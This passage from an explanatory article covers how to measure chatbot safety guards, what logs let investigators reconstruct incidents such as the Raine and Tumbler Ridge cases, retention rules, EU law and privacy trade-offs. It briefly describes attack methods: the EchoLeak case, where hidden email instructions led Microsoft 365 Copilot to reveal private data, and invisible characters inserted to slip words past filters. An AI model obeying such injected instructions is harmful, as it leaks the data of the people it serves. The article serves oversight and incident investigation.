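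The invented service can check its set-up in a similar way by replaying requests that passed. The model originally gave harmful answers to 80 of the 200 harmful requests that the guard missed. If a replay of those 200 produces only 20 harmful answers, the set-up is missing something, and the company shouldn't trust its results for blocked requests. A result close to 80 would be encouraging, though the blocked requests might depend on something the others don't.

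Very rare behaviour is hard to find by replaying ordinary traffic. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. This is less of a problem with blocked requests, because the guard has already picked out the requests most likely to cause harm.

Researchers outside the company usually don't have the blocked requests. OpenAI tested a public alternative by replaying about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Estimates from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Public chats can give outsiders a rough idea of how a model behaves, but they can't show what a particular guard blocked.

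### Why one answer may not be enough

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran the same harmful prompts repeatedly and found that the outcome changed between runs for 7.8% of them at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. A single run misclassified 7.6% of prompts. The paper recommends at least three runs per prompt for benchmarks and at least ten for deployment decisions.

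A reviewer who needs only a total can usually run each blocked request once, because random variation averages out across requests. If the model would answer each of the 800 blocked harmful requests a quarter of the time, one replay of each gives about 200 harmful answers, with a standard error of about 12.

Replaying a request only once can be badly misleading. Suppose the model would answer a request one time in five. A single replay will most likely produce a refusal, and the first three replays will all produce refusals about half the time. Even ten replays have an 11% chance of producing no answer. An investigator who replays the request once and reports that the model "would have refused" is therefore claiming too much. Replaying each of the hypothetical service's 1,200 flagged requests ten times would take 12,000 responses, about 12% of its normal output, so it makes sense to repeat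 only the cases that matter.

### People who try again, and people who leave

All the error estimates so far assume that requests are independent, but often they aren't. Manapat notes that a fraudster whose card is declined may try it ten times in a row. With a 5% pass-through, someone who sends a blocked request ten times has a 40% chance of getting it through at least once, so the most persistent attackers are the most likely to succeed.

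Retries also distort the count of prevented answers. Suppose the invented service's 200 came from 20 people who each sent the same request ten times because the guard kept blocking it. Without the guard, each would have received an answer the first time and stopped. So the guard prevented 20 harmful answers, but a shadow run or a replay of every request would still produce 200.

Manapat's solution is to decide once per payment session whether to let every attempt through or block them all. A chatbot could do the same for each conversation, or for each user, since anyone can start a new conversation. If the company exempts a random 5% of users from the guard, it can see how many questions they ask when nothing blocks them.

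This produces fewer independent observations. In the example with 20 people, an average of one gets through, and the estimate averages 20 with a standard error of about 19. There is a 36% chance that nobody gets through and the estimate is zero. The company would need much more traffic to get a useful answer. A person who makes several accounts can also still get several chances to get through.

Other users give up, and Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured this for refusals by the model itself, using the randomness described above. The same model sometimes refuses one prompt and answers a nearly identical one, so he could compare what the users did next. He applied the method to 15 models in two public chat collections, treating messages from the same user as related. For about half of the models he could measure precisely, a refusal made people 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue.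 The rest showed no clear effect. One model's refusals seemed to make people more likely to continue, but this was because persistent users were retrying.

The method costs about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations, but it needs chance to play some part in which requests are blocked. If a guard always blocks a certain text, a company would have to let some requests containing it through at random.

Some people who leave after a refusal go to a competitor. One user interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of people who had turned to chatbots for mental health support, described switching from ChatGPT to Gemini after refusals. ChatGPT's log would show a refusal and then no further messages. Even a perfect estimate of what ChatGPT would have written couldn't show what Gemini told that user or whether it helped.

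### Retraining a guard on what it let through

A company can make its filter worse by retraining it only on what the filter let through. In Manapat's account, Stripe deployed a fraud model and trained a replacement the same way a year later, but the replacement was much worse. He thinks this was mainly because the first model had blocked much of the obvious fraud, leaving few examples of it in the new training data, rather than because fraudsters had adapted. In the abstract of another version of the talk, Manapat warns that a model trained on such data will be biased towards the fraud its predecessor missed.

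Suppose the invented service trains a new guard only on the requests that passed. The training data include the 200 harmful requests that the old guard missed but none of the 800 more obvious ones it blocked. The new guard catches 150 of the 200 but only half of the 800. Its recall is 550 out of 1,000, or 55%, compared with 80% for the old guard.

A test on the same kind of data would hide the problem. Among requests that passed, the new guard catches 150 of 200 harmful ones, while the old guard by definition caught none. The company might well replace the old guard with the new one, even though the new one is worse. A 5% pass-through would prevent this by adding about 40 of the obvious requests, each with a weight of 20, to both the training and test data.

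Selective data can make a model much worse, as Pinterest's results show. Gao and colleagues tried several ways of choosing examples for retraining and measured what share of low-quality posts each new model would miss if it automatically passed the lowest-scoring half of posts. In the final month, the model retrained on a random selection of past examples missed about 16%, while the one retrained on examples that the previous model had got wrong missed 72%. Those examples included only the mistakes that Pinterest's reviewers had happened to see.

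A mixed selection worked better. Over six months of simulated updates, models trained on a controlled mix of typical, uncertain and recent posts missed 13% on average, compared with 18% for random selection and 22% for the original model left unchanged.

A chatbot company whose guard judges only requests has an easier option than Stripe. It can label the blocked requests in its log as harmful or harmless and add them to the training data. A guard that judges answers is harder to retrain from a log, because the blocked requests have no answers to label until a shadow run or a replay produces them. Sharma and colleagues avoided depending on filtered traffic by training their classifiers mainly on artificial examples and collecting harmless ones from contractors.

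## What an incident review can reconstruct, and from whose records

An incident review usually starts with one person's conversations rather than a large set of blocked requests. After a death, or after an agent emails a customer list to a stranger, an investigator wants to know what the service wrote and who could have intervened. How much the investigator can find out depends on the guard's design and on who still has the records.

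### What each design leaves behind

The table assumes that the service keeps requests, delivered answers and verdicts, and records the time of each. For the fallback, it also assumes that the guard acts before the first model writes anything.

| Design | The request | The requested model's answer | The delivered answer | The guard's verdict | Who could have acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input block | Kept | Never existed | A refusal message | On the request, before any answer | The guard did. Staff could also have reviewed the account |
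| Output block, original discarded | Kept | Existed, but the text is gone | A refusal message | On a text nobody can reread | The guard did. Staff could have reviewed the requests |
| Output block, original kept | Kept | Kept | A refusal message | On a text that a reviewer can check | The guard did. Staff could have read everything |
| Fallback | Kept | Never existed | The second model's answer | On the request, before the switch | The guard switched models. Staff could have reviewed the account |
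| Annotation | Kept | Kept | The same text | On a text that a reviewer can check | Anyone who read the label in time |

The last column is the hardest to fill in from a log. A verdict has no effect until a person or a program reads it, and few of the record formats described so far have a field for who read it. Blocking a message also doesn't settle what to do about the sender. An investigator may find that the guard blocked 50 requests from one account and that nobody at the company ever looked into it.

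Two court cases show how much this matters. Both involve ChatGPT, and in both the plaintiffs rely on what OpenAI's own systems had flagged.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that the company's moderation technology scored every message and uploaded image for self-harm and other risks, but never stopped a conversation. If that is right, the guard only annotated. The complaint gives these figures, all of which are allegations:

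- 377 messages flagged for self-harm, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%
- two or three flagged messages a week in December 2024, and more than 20 a week by April 2025
- a score of 0% for the last photograph he uploaded, on the day he died

More than half of the flagged messages, 196 of the 377, scored 50% or less. A company could reasonably defend ignoring one message that scored 40%, but it would be much harder to defend ignoring hundreds of flags on the same teenager's account. Only a log that keeps low scores and links them to an account can show that pattern.

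Some of the increase may reflect heavier use. According to the complaint, he went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, so the flagged share may have changed little. But for anyone deciding whether to help a person, 20 flagged messages a week are alarming, however much else that person writes.

The 0% score is also evidence, because it shows that the guard checked the photograph and failed to detect the danger. A log that recorded only blocks would have no entry for it. A few messages later, after he had explained in words what he meant, ChatGPT's reply included "I know what you're asking". A reviewer who had only the image score would conclude that the service had no sign of the danger that night, but the text of the conversation shows that it did.

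These scores show what OpenAI had on file only if they were calculated at the time of the chats. Otherwise, they show what its classifier, perhaps in a different version, could have found. The complaint describes the scores as real-time records, but it attributes the 0% to the Moderation API, a classifier that OpenAI also offers to outside developers. Anyone with the recovered chats could have run them through that tool after his death. Fortune (2025) reported the figure of 377 on August 27, 2025, early in the litigation, which is consistent with either explanation.

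The complaint moves between the two. It also describes an analysis of whole conversations that OpenAI was able to run, and alleges what this "would have revealed". No log entry can confirm that allegation, because it is about a check OpenAI could have made.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Its court filing said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). A reply can recommend a helpline in one sentence and do harm in the next, so this figure is compatible with the 377 flags, and neither count can replace reading the conversations.

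The two sides have also argued over how much of the text to make public. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the original complaint used "selective portions of his chats". It gave the court the transcripts under seal. A December 2025 update noted that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

The family first learned of the conversations by searching his devices. The complaint argues that ChatGPT's role otherwise "would have remained hidden forever". Until then, nobody outside the company knew there was a reason to ask for OpenAI's logs, however good they were.

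### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's misuse-detection systems flagged an account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI banned the account but didn't tell the police. On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and brother at home, six people at the local secondary school, and then herself.

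Van Rootselaar had a second account besides the one OpenAI banned. OpenAI's Ann O'Leary told the Canadian government that the company discovered it only after police named the shooter, according to The Canadian Press (2026). A reviewer who had only the banned account's records would miss everything that happened after the ban. The response would look successful, because those records would show that a guard detected a threat, the company acted, and the conversations ended.

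CFJC Today's *Court documents reveal confusion around number of shooters in Tumbler Ridge killings* (2026) draws on police documents to describe how investigators obtained the records. On February 15, the FBI told investigators that OpenAI had located two accounts. On March 3, an officer asked an OpenAI lawyer how the company keeps prompts and responses. Three days later, a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over the records of both accounts within 14 days. Police had also seized the shooter's phone and laptops, so they could compare OpenAI's copy with whatever was on those devices.

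The main dispute is about what happened inside OpenAI between the flag and the ban. In February, the company told CBS News that it had considered alerting law enforcement but concluded that the account posed no credible risk of serious physical harm. According to Michigan Public (2026), lawsuits filed in April allege that the automated system had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning" and that a safety team urged management to notify the authorities. The plaintiffs allege that the company's leaders refused in order to protect its reputation.

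Thirty more lawsuits followed in September, with new allegations about executives, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* that the province then filed its own. OpenAI's Jason Kwon has defended how the company makes these decisions. MobileSyrup quotes him as writing that its automated systems "leave the toughest calls to human judgment", within standards meant to limit discretion.

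In a safety log, the flag and its date show what the system had detected by June 2025, and the text of the chats lets a reviewer judge whether the risk looked credible. Any record of whether staff urged a referral, and why someone decided against it, will be in emails and case notes instead.

OpenAI has since changed its position on the referral. In a letter of February 26, O'Leary (2026) wrote that OpenAI would report the banned account to the police if it found the account today. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised to the town for not alerting the police. Neither statement shows what the staff recommended in June.

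On December 3, 2026, a US judge refused OpenAI's request to keep all the chat logs sealed and ordered their release on December 8, apart from conversations about weapons and explosives. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), the ruling calls ChatGPT's responses to someone who identified herself as a struggling minor "a central issue in these cases". If an input guard had blocked those prompts, the court would have no responses to examine, but there would probably also be fewer grounds for a lawsuit.

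### What a company knew and what it could have known

A count of blocks can't support either case. If the invented service reports 1,200 blocks, they may come from 1,200 people, or 377 of them may come from one teenager. Even with the requests attached, a count by category doesn't show that one person's messages were getting worse. Annotations that include the account, time and score show that change and the date from which the company could have known about it.

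A score that nobody read shows that the information was available, not that anyone knew it. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI acknowledges that it considered a referral, so somebody must have looked at the user's account. An investigator should distinguish an unread flag from a bad decision, because the remedy for the first is more reviewers or better sorting, while the remedy for the second is a different rule for when to call the police.

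Keeping annotations also lets a company review flagged messages again. Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that Canada's AI minister asked OpenAI in March 2026 to re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the police. A company that had kept only totals couldn't do this. Even a complete re-examination would leave out messages that no guard had flagged.

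A flag that looks like a clear warning after a killing may have looked much like thousands of others beforehand. Kwon puts ChatGPT's users at more than one billion. If a guard flagged one in 10,000 of them for violence, that would be more than 100,000 accounts, and almost none of those people would go on to shoot anyone. To judge the company fairly, an investigator needs a sample of other accounts with similar flags from the same month and a record of what the company did about them. A decision not to refer the shooter's account to the police looks much worse if the company normally referred such accounts than if it had never referred one.

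### Who holds which records

OpenAI both made the model and ran the app in these cases, so it held most of the evidence. Often different companies do these two jobs. If a bank runs a chatbot on a model from Anthropic, for example, the records are in three places.

| Holder | Usually has | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Messages and answers as the app displayed them, screenshots, files on the device | Verdicts, withheld answers, the developer's instructions |
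| The company running the app | The developer's instructions, the model's responses, verdicts from its own guards | The provider's internal scores and deleted drafts |
| The model's provider | The text sent to and from the model, the scores, the model and guard versions | What the app displayed and what the user did next |

If a bank's customer complains about dangerous advice, the model's provider can show what the model wrote, but the bank's software may have edited it before display. The bank should save the provider's request ID with each message. Without the ID, reviewers have to match the two companies' records by time and text, which is slow and may not work if either company has edited the text.

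A provider may also withhold some records from its customers. Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have the model's reasoning, the text it writes before answering. But Anthropic never returns the raw reasoning of Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Customers get an empty field by default and a summary at most, so an investigator who wants the original would have to ask Anthropic. The original might not be worth a long dispute, since Ezell and colleagues caution that this text doesn't always reflect how a model arrived at its answer.

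When an incident involves an AI agent, the evidence is spread more widely. In the EchoLeak flaw, which researchers reported to Microsoft in 2025, hidden instructions in an email could make the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues point out that public notices describe what could happen but not how or why Copilot complied. To find out, a reviewer would need the email, the intermediate prompts, Copilot's reasoning, and the record of changes to Microsoft's defences. The email would be in the customer's mailbox, and Microsoft would hold much of the rest.

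Users may have the missing information in such cases. They know which accounts they let an agent access and which programs were on their computers, and Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers ask them to volunteer this.

### How long providers keep the text

Under a *zero data retention* contract, a provider agrees not to store a customer's requests and answers, except where the law requires it. Ezell and colleagues reported in August 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic offered such contracts to approved customers. The customer can still keep its own log, which may then be the only copy. If the customer keeps nothing either, an investigator has to rely on the user's screenshots.

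Anthropic requires 30-day retention for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so neither is available under zero data retention. A hospital that insists on zero retention has to choose another model, so the choice of model also determines whether the provider will have any evidence.

Keeping logs for 30 days is long enough to investigate harms that are noticed quickly, such as an agent deleting a database, but too short for harms that take longer to surface. At least 225 days passed between the June ban and the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and the production order came more than three weeks after that. If OpenAI had deleted everything after 30 days, police would have received nothing from the banned account. They would have received only the last few weeks of logs from the other account, and only if someone had stopped the deletion right after the shooting.

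Providers therefore often keep flagged content for longer. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic normally deleted inputs and outputs after 30 days but could keep them for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policy. Two years would have been more than long enough to preserve the records of the flagged account in the Tumbler Ridge case.

However, this rule brings back the missing-data problem in another form. After a month, the invented service would still have its 1,200 flagged requests, but it would have deleted the 80 harmful answers to requests the guard missed. A reviewer of the older records would find hundreds of catches and no misses. Keeping a random share of unflagged conversations for just as long would correct the statistics, but it would rarely save the particular conversation an investigator needs.

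### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has rules on logs and incident reports. The four articles that matter most here apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit, but usually not to general chatbots.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider | A system that can automatically record events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring its operation |
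| 19 | The provider | Keeping those logs for at least six months, where it controls them |
| 26 | The organisation using the system | Keeping the logs it controls for at least six months, and reporting serious incidents to the provider and the authorities |
| 73 | The provider | Reporting a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or 10 days if someone has died |

Article 73 sets a shorter reporting deadline of two days for incidents such as serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It also requires a provider to tell the authorities before changing the system in ways that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. This helps anyone who wants to replay a request, because a company that rushes to fix a guard may destroy the version that failed.

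These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. EU lawmakers have since agreed to postpone the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it cannot apply in practice until those dates.

None of the four articles expressly requires anyone to keep the original answer. Article 12 refers to "events" and lists what the log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. A regulator could argue that a withheld answer helps identify a risk and therefore belongs in the log. But an entry such as "14:02, output blocked, violence" also records an event, and a company could plausibly claim that it is enough.

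The six-month minimum is also shorter than the time between the ban and the shooting in Tumbler Ridge. Article 73 covers harm that has happened, so nobody has to report it when a guard blocks a recipe for a nerve agent, even though a regulator would learn more from that near-miss than from many small accidents.

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. Ezell and colleagues quote a 2025 draft of the code of practice for these companies, which called for the chain of events leading to an incident "as far as it is reconstructable". That qualifier sensibly allows for evidence nobody could have kept, but it also lets a company that logs very little comply with a short report.

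### The privacy objection

The strongest reason not to keep everything is that people tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell anyone else. A store of conversations flagged by a guard collects the worst of these, including suicidal thoughts, sexual and violent fantasies, and confessions, each linked to an account. This makes it an attractive target for a thief or a curious employee. Most of the people in it have done nothing wrong, and some were flagged only by mistake.

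A company's promise of confidentiality also has limits. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, OpenAI cited the Stored Communications Act, a US law that protects electronic communications, but the judge found that the company hadn't shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. Its argument under British Columbia's privacy law also failed. Although the public interest in these particular logs is very strong and much of their content had already appeared in the press, the ruling shows that a conversation still on record can end up in open court against the company's wishes.

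Four partial remedies reduce the danger, each at some cost to the evidence:

| What the service keeps | What a reviewer can still prove | What the reviewer can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the texts | That a transcript from someone else matches what the service logged | The content of any text that nobody else has |
| The text of a random 5% | How often something happens | What happened in most individual cases |
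| The full text, with restricted access | Everything the log recorded | Nothing is lost, but theft or a court order can still expose the text |
| The full text for 30 days | What happened recently | What happened in a case that surfaces later |

Hashes work best for delivered answers. Suppose a family finds a chat on a phone and the company has kept only a hash of each message. If the hashes match, neither side can claim that the other changed the words. A hash of the whole conversation can also show whether the family left messages out, the kind of complaint OpenAI made in *Raine*, because a missing message changes that hash. Hashes of individual messages can't show this. The text has to match exactly, so a retyped screenshot with one different space will fail.

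Hashes are nearly useless for withheld answers. The user never received the text, so nobody has a copy to compare, and rerunning the request will almost certainly produce different wording. Hashes also protect short messages badly. Someone who steals the hash of a phone number can hash every possible number until one matches, unless the company mixed in a secret key.

Sampling works well for estimating the rates discussed in earlier sections but poorly for reconstructing incidents. If OpenAI had kept a random 5% of messages, it would have about 19 of the 377 counted in the *Raine* complaint, enough to show a problem but not how it developed. If it had instead kept every message from a random 5% of accounts, there is a 95% chance it would have none of them.

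**Restricted access** preserves the most evidence. A company can store texts separately from the ordinary logs, encrypt them, and require two people to approve each viewing. It should also log each viewing, to deter snooping and to help show who knew about an account. However, everyone has to trust the company, even when it is the defendant in a lawsuit.

Short retention protects people because nobody can steal or subpoena deleted text, but only if deletion happens on time. Even options that sound like no logging may keep some logs. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) noted that a no-logging option from Google still kept them for 72 hours. If an incident surfaces the same afternoon, three days is enough time to preserve the logs, provided somebody can suspend deletion.

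A service can combine these remedies by deleting most text after 30 days, keeping the verdicts and hashes for longer, and holding flagged text under restricted access. The hardest case is when harm involving someone who never triggered the guard comes to light a year later. To still have that person's conversations, the service would have to keep everyone's, which would sacrifice too much privacy.

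### A minimum record

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers store the inputs and outputs of every component by default, including classifiers and other guards, and extend the storage period when an investigation needs it. That is the right default for the first month. A smaller record, based largely on their list, could last longer:

| What to record | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|
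| Request ID, account code and times | To put events in order and match records from different companies |
| The requested model and the model that answered, with versions | To identify fallbacks and replay the request |
| Each guard's name, version, threshold and position | To interpret its score |
| Each verdict and each action, in separate fields | To distinguish what the guard found from what the service did |
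| Whether each guard ran, failed or never started | To avoid mistaking a missing check for a clean result |
| Whether an original answer existed, and whether the service delivered it | To separate input blocks from output blocks |
| Hashes of the request, the delivered answer and the whole conversation | To check transcripts from other people |
| Who reviewed a flag, when, what they recommended, and who decided | To show what the company knew |

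The last row was added to Ezell and colleagues' list because of Tumbler Ridge. Without this record, a court has to work out what the safety team recommended from memories and emails. A company's lawyers may dislike the record because it would show a court what the team recommended, but a reviewer who made a careful decision on weak evidence would benefit from having written down why.

This record contains no conversation text, so a service could keep it for every request. It would still be personal data, because a row of self-harm scores under an account code reveals a lot about the account's owner. The key that links codes to names should therefore be stored separately.

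For flagged requests, the service should also keep the request, the earlier conversation, the original answer if there was one, and the delivered answer, all under restricted access. Keeping these records for a year would have been long enough in both court cases. Police got their order in Tumbler Ridge about nine months after the ban, and *Raine* became public about eight months after the flagged messages of December 2024. The service should keep the same records for a random 1% of unflagged requests. The invented service would then keep long-term text for 1,200 flagged requests and about 990 others, or roughly 2% of its traffic.

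Some withheld answers, such as working instructions for a weapon, are too dangerous to keep for a year. A reviewer could read one within the first month, record whether it would have worked, and delete it. The judge in the Tumbler Ridge cases made a similar exception by leaving the weapons conversations out of the release. Later investigators would have to rely on the first reviewer's judgement, so two people should assess each answer independently before deleting it.

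The log also needs to store the raw input. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, describe attackers who put invisible characters inside a word like "steal", so that a person reads it normally but a filter doesn't recognise it. They recommend comparing the raw input with a cleaned-up version. If the log stored only the cleaned-up version, a reviewer couldn't see why the filter missed the word. They also suggest hashing the passages a chatbot retrieves, which can reveal whether somebody later changed a document.

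Reviewers of an incident involving an agent need more than the conversation. Ezell and colleagues want a record of every action the agent attempted, what each tool returned, and the tool's state before, during and after, such as the contents of a shopping cart. If an agent orders 500 chairs instead of five, the conversation may contain only "Order placed", while the cart shows whether the agent typed the wrong number or the shop's website changed it.

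With this record, the court in *Raine* could find out when each score was calculated and whether anyone at OpenAI had read it. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs could learn who recommended what in June 2025. If no guard had flagged the shooter's second account, though, its text would have been kept for 30 days, and investigators would have had only the final month of conversations, the scores and hashes from before that, and whatever was on her laptops.
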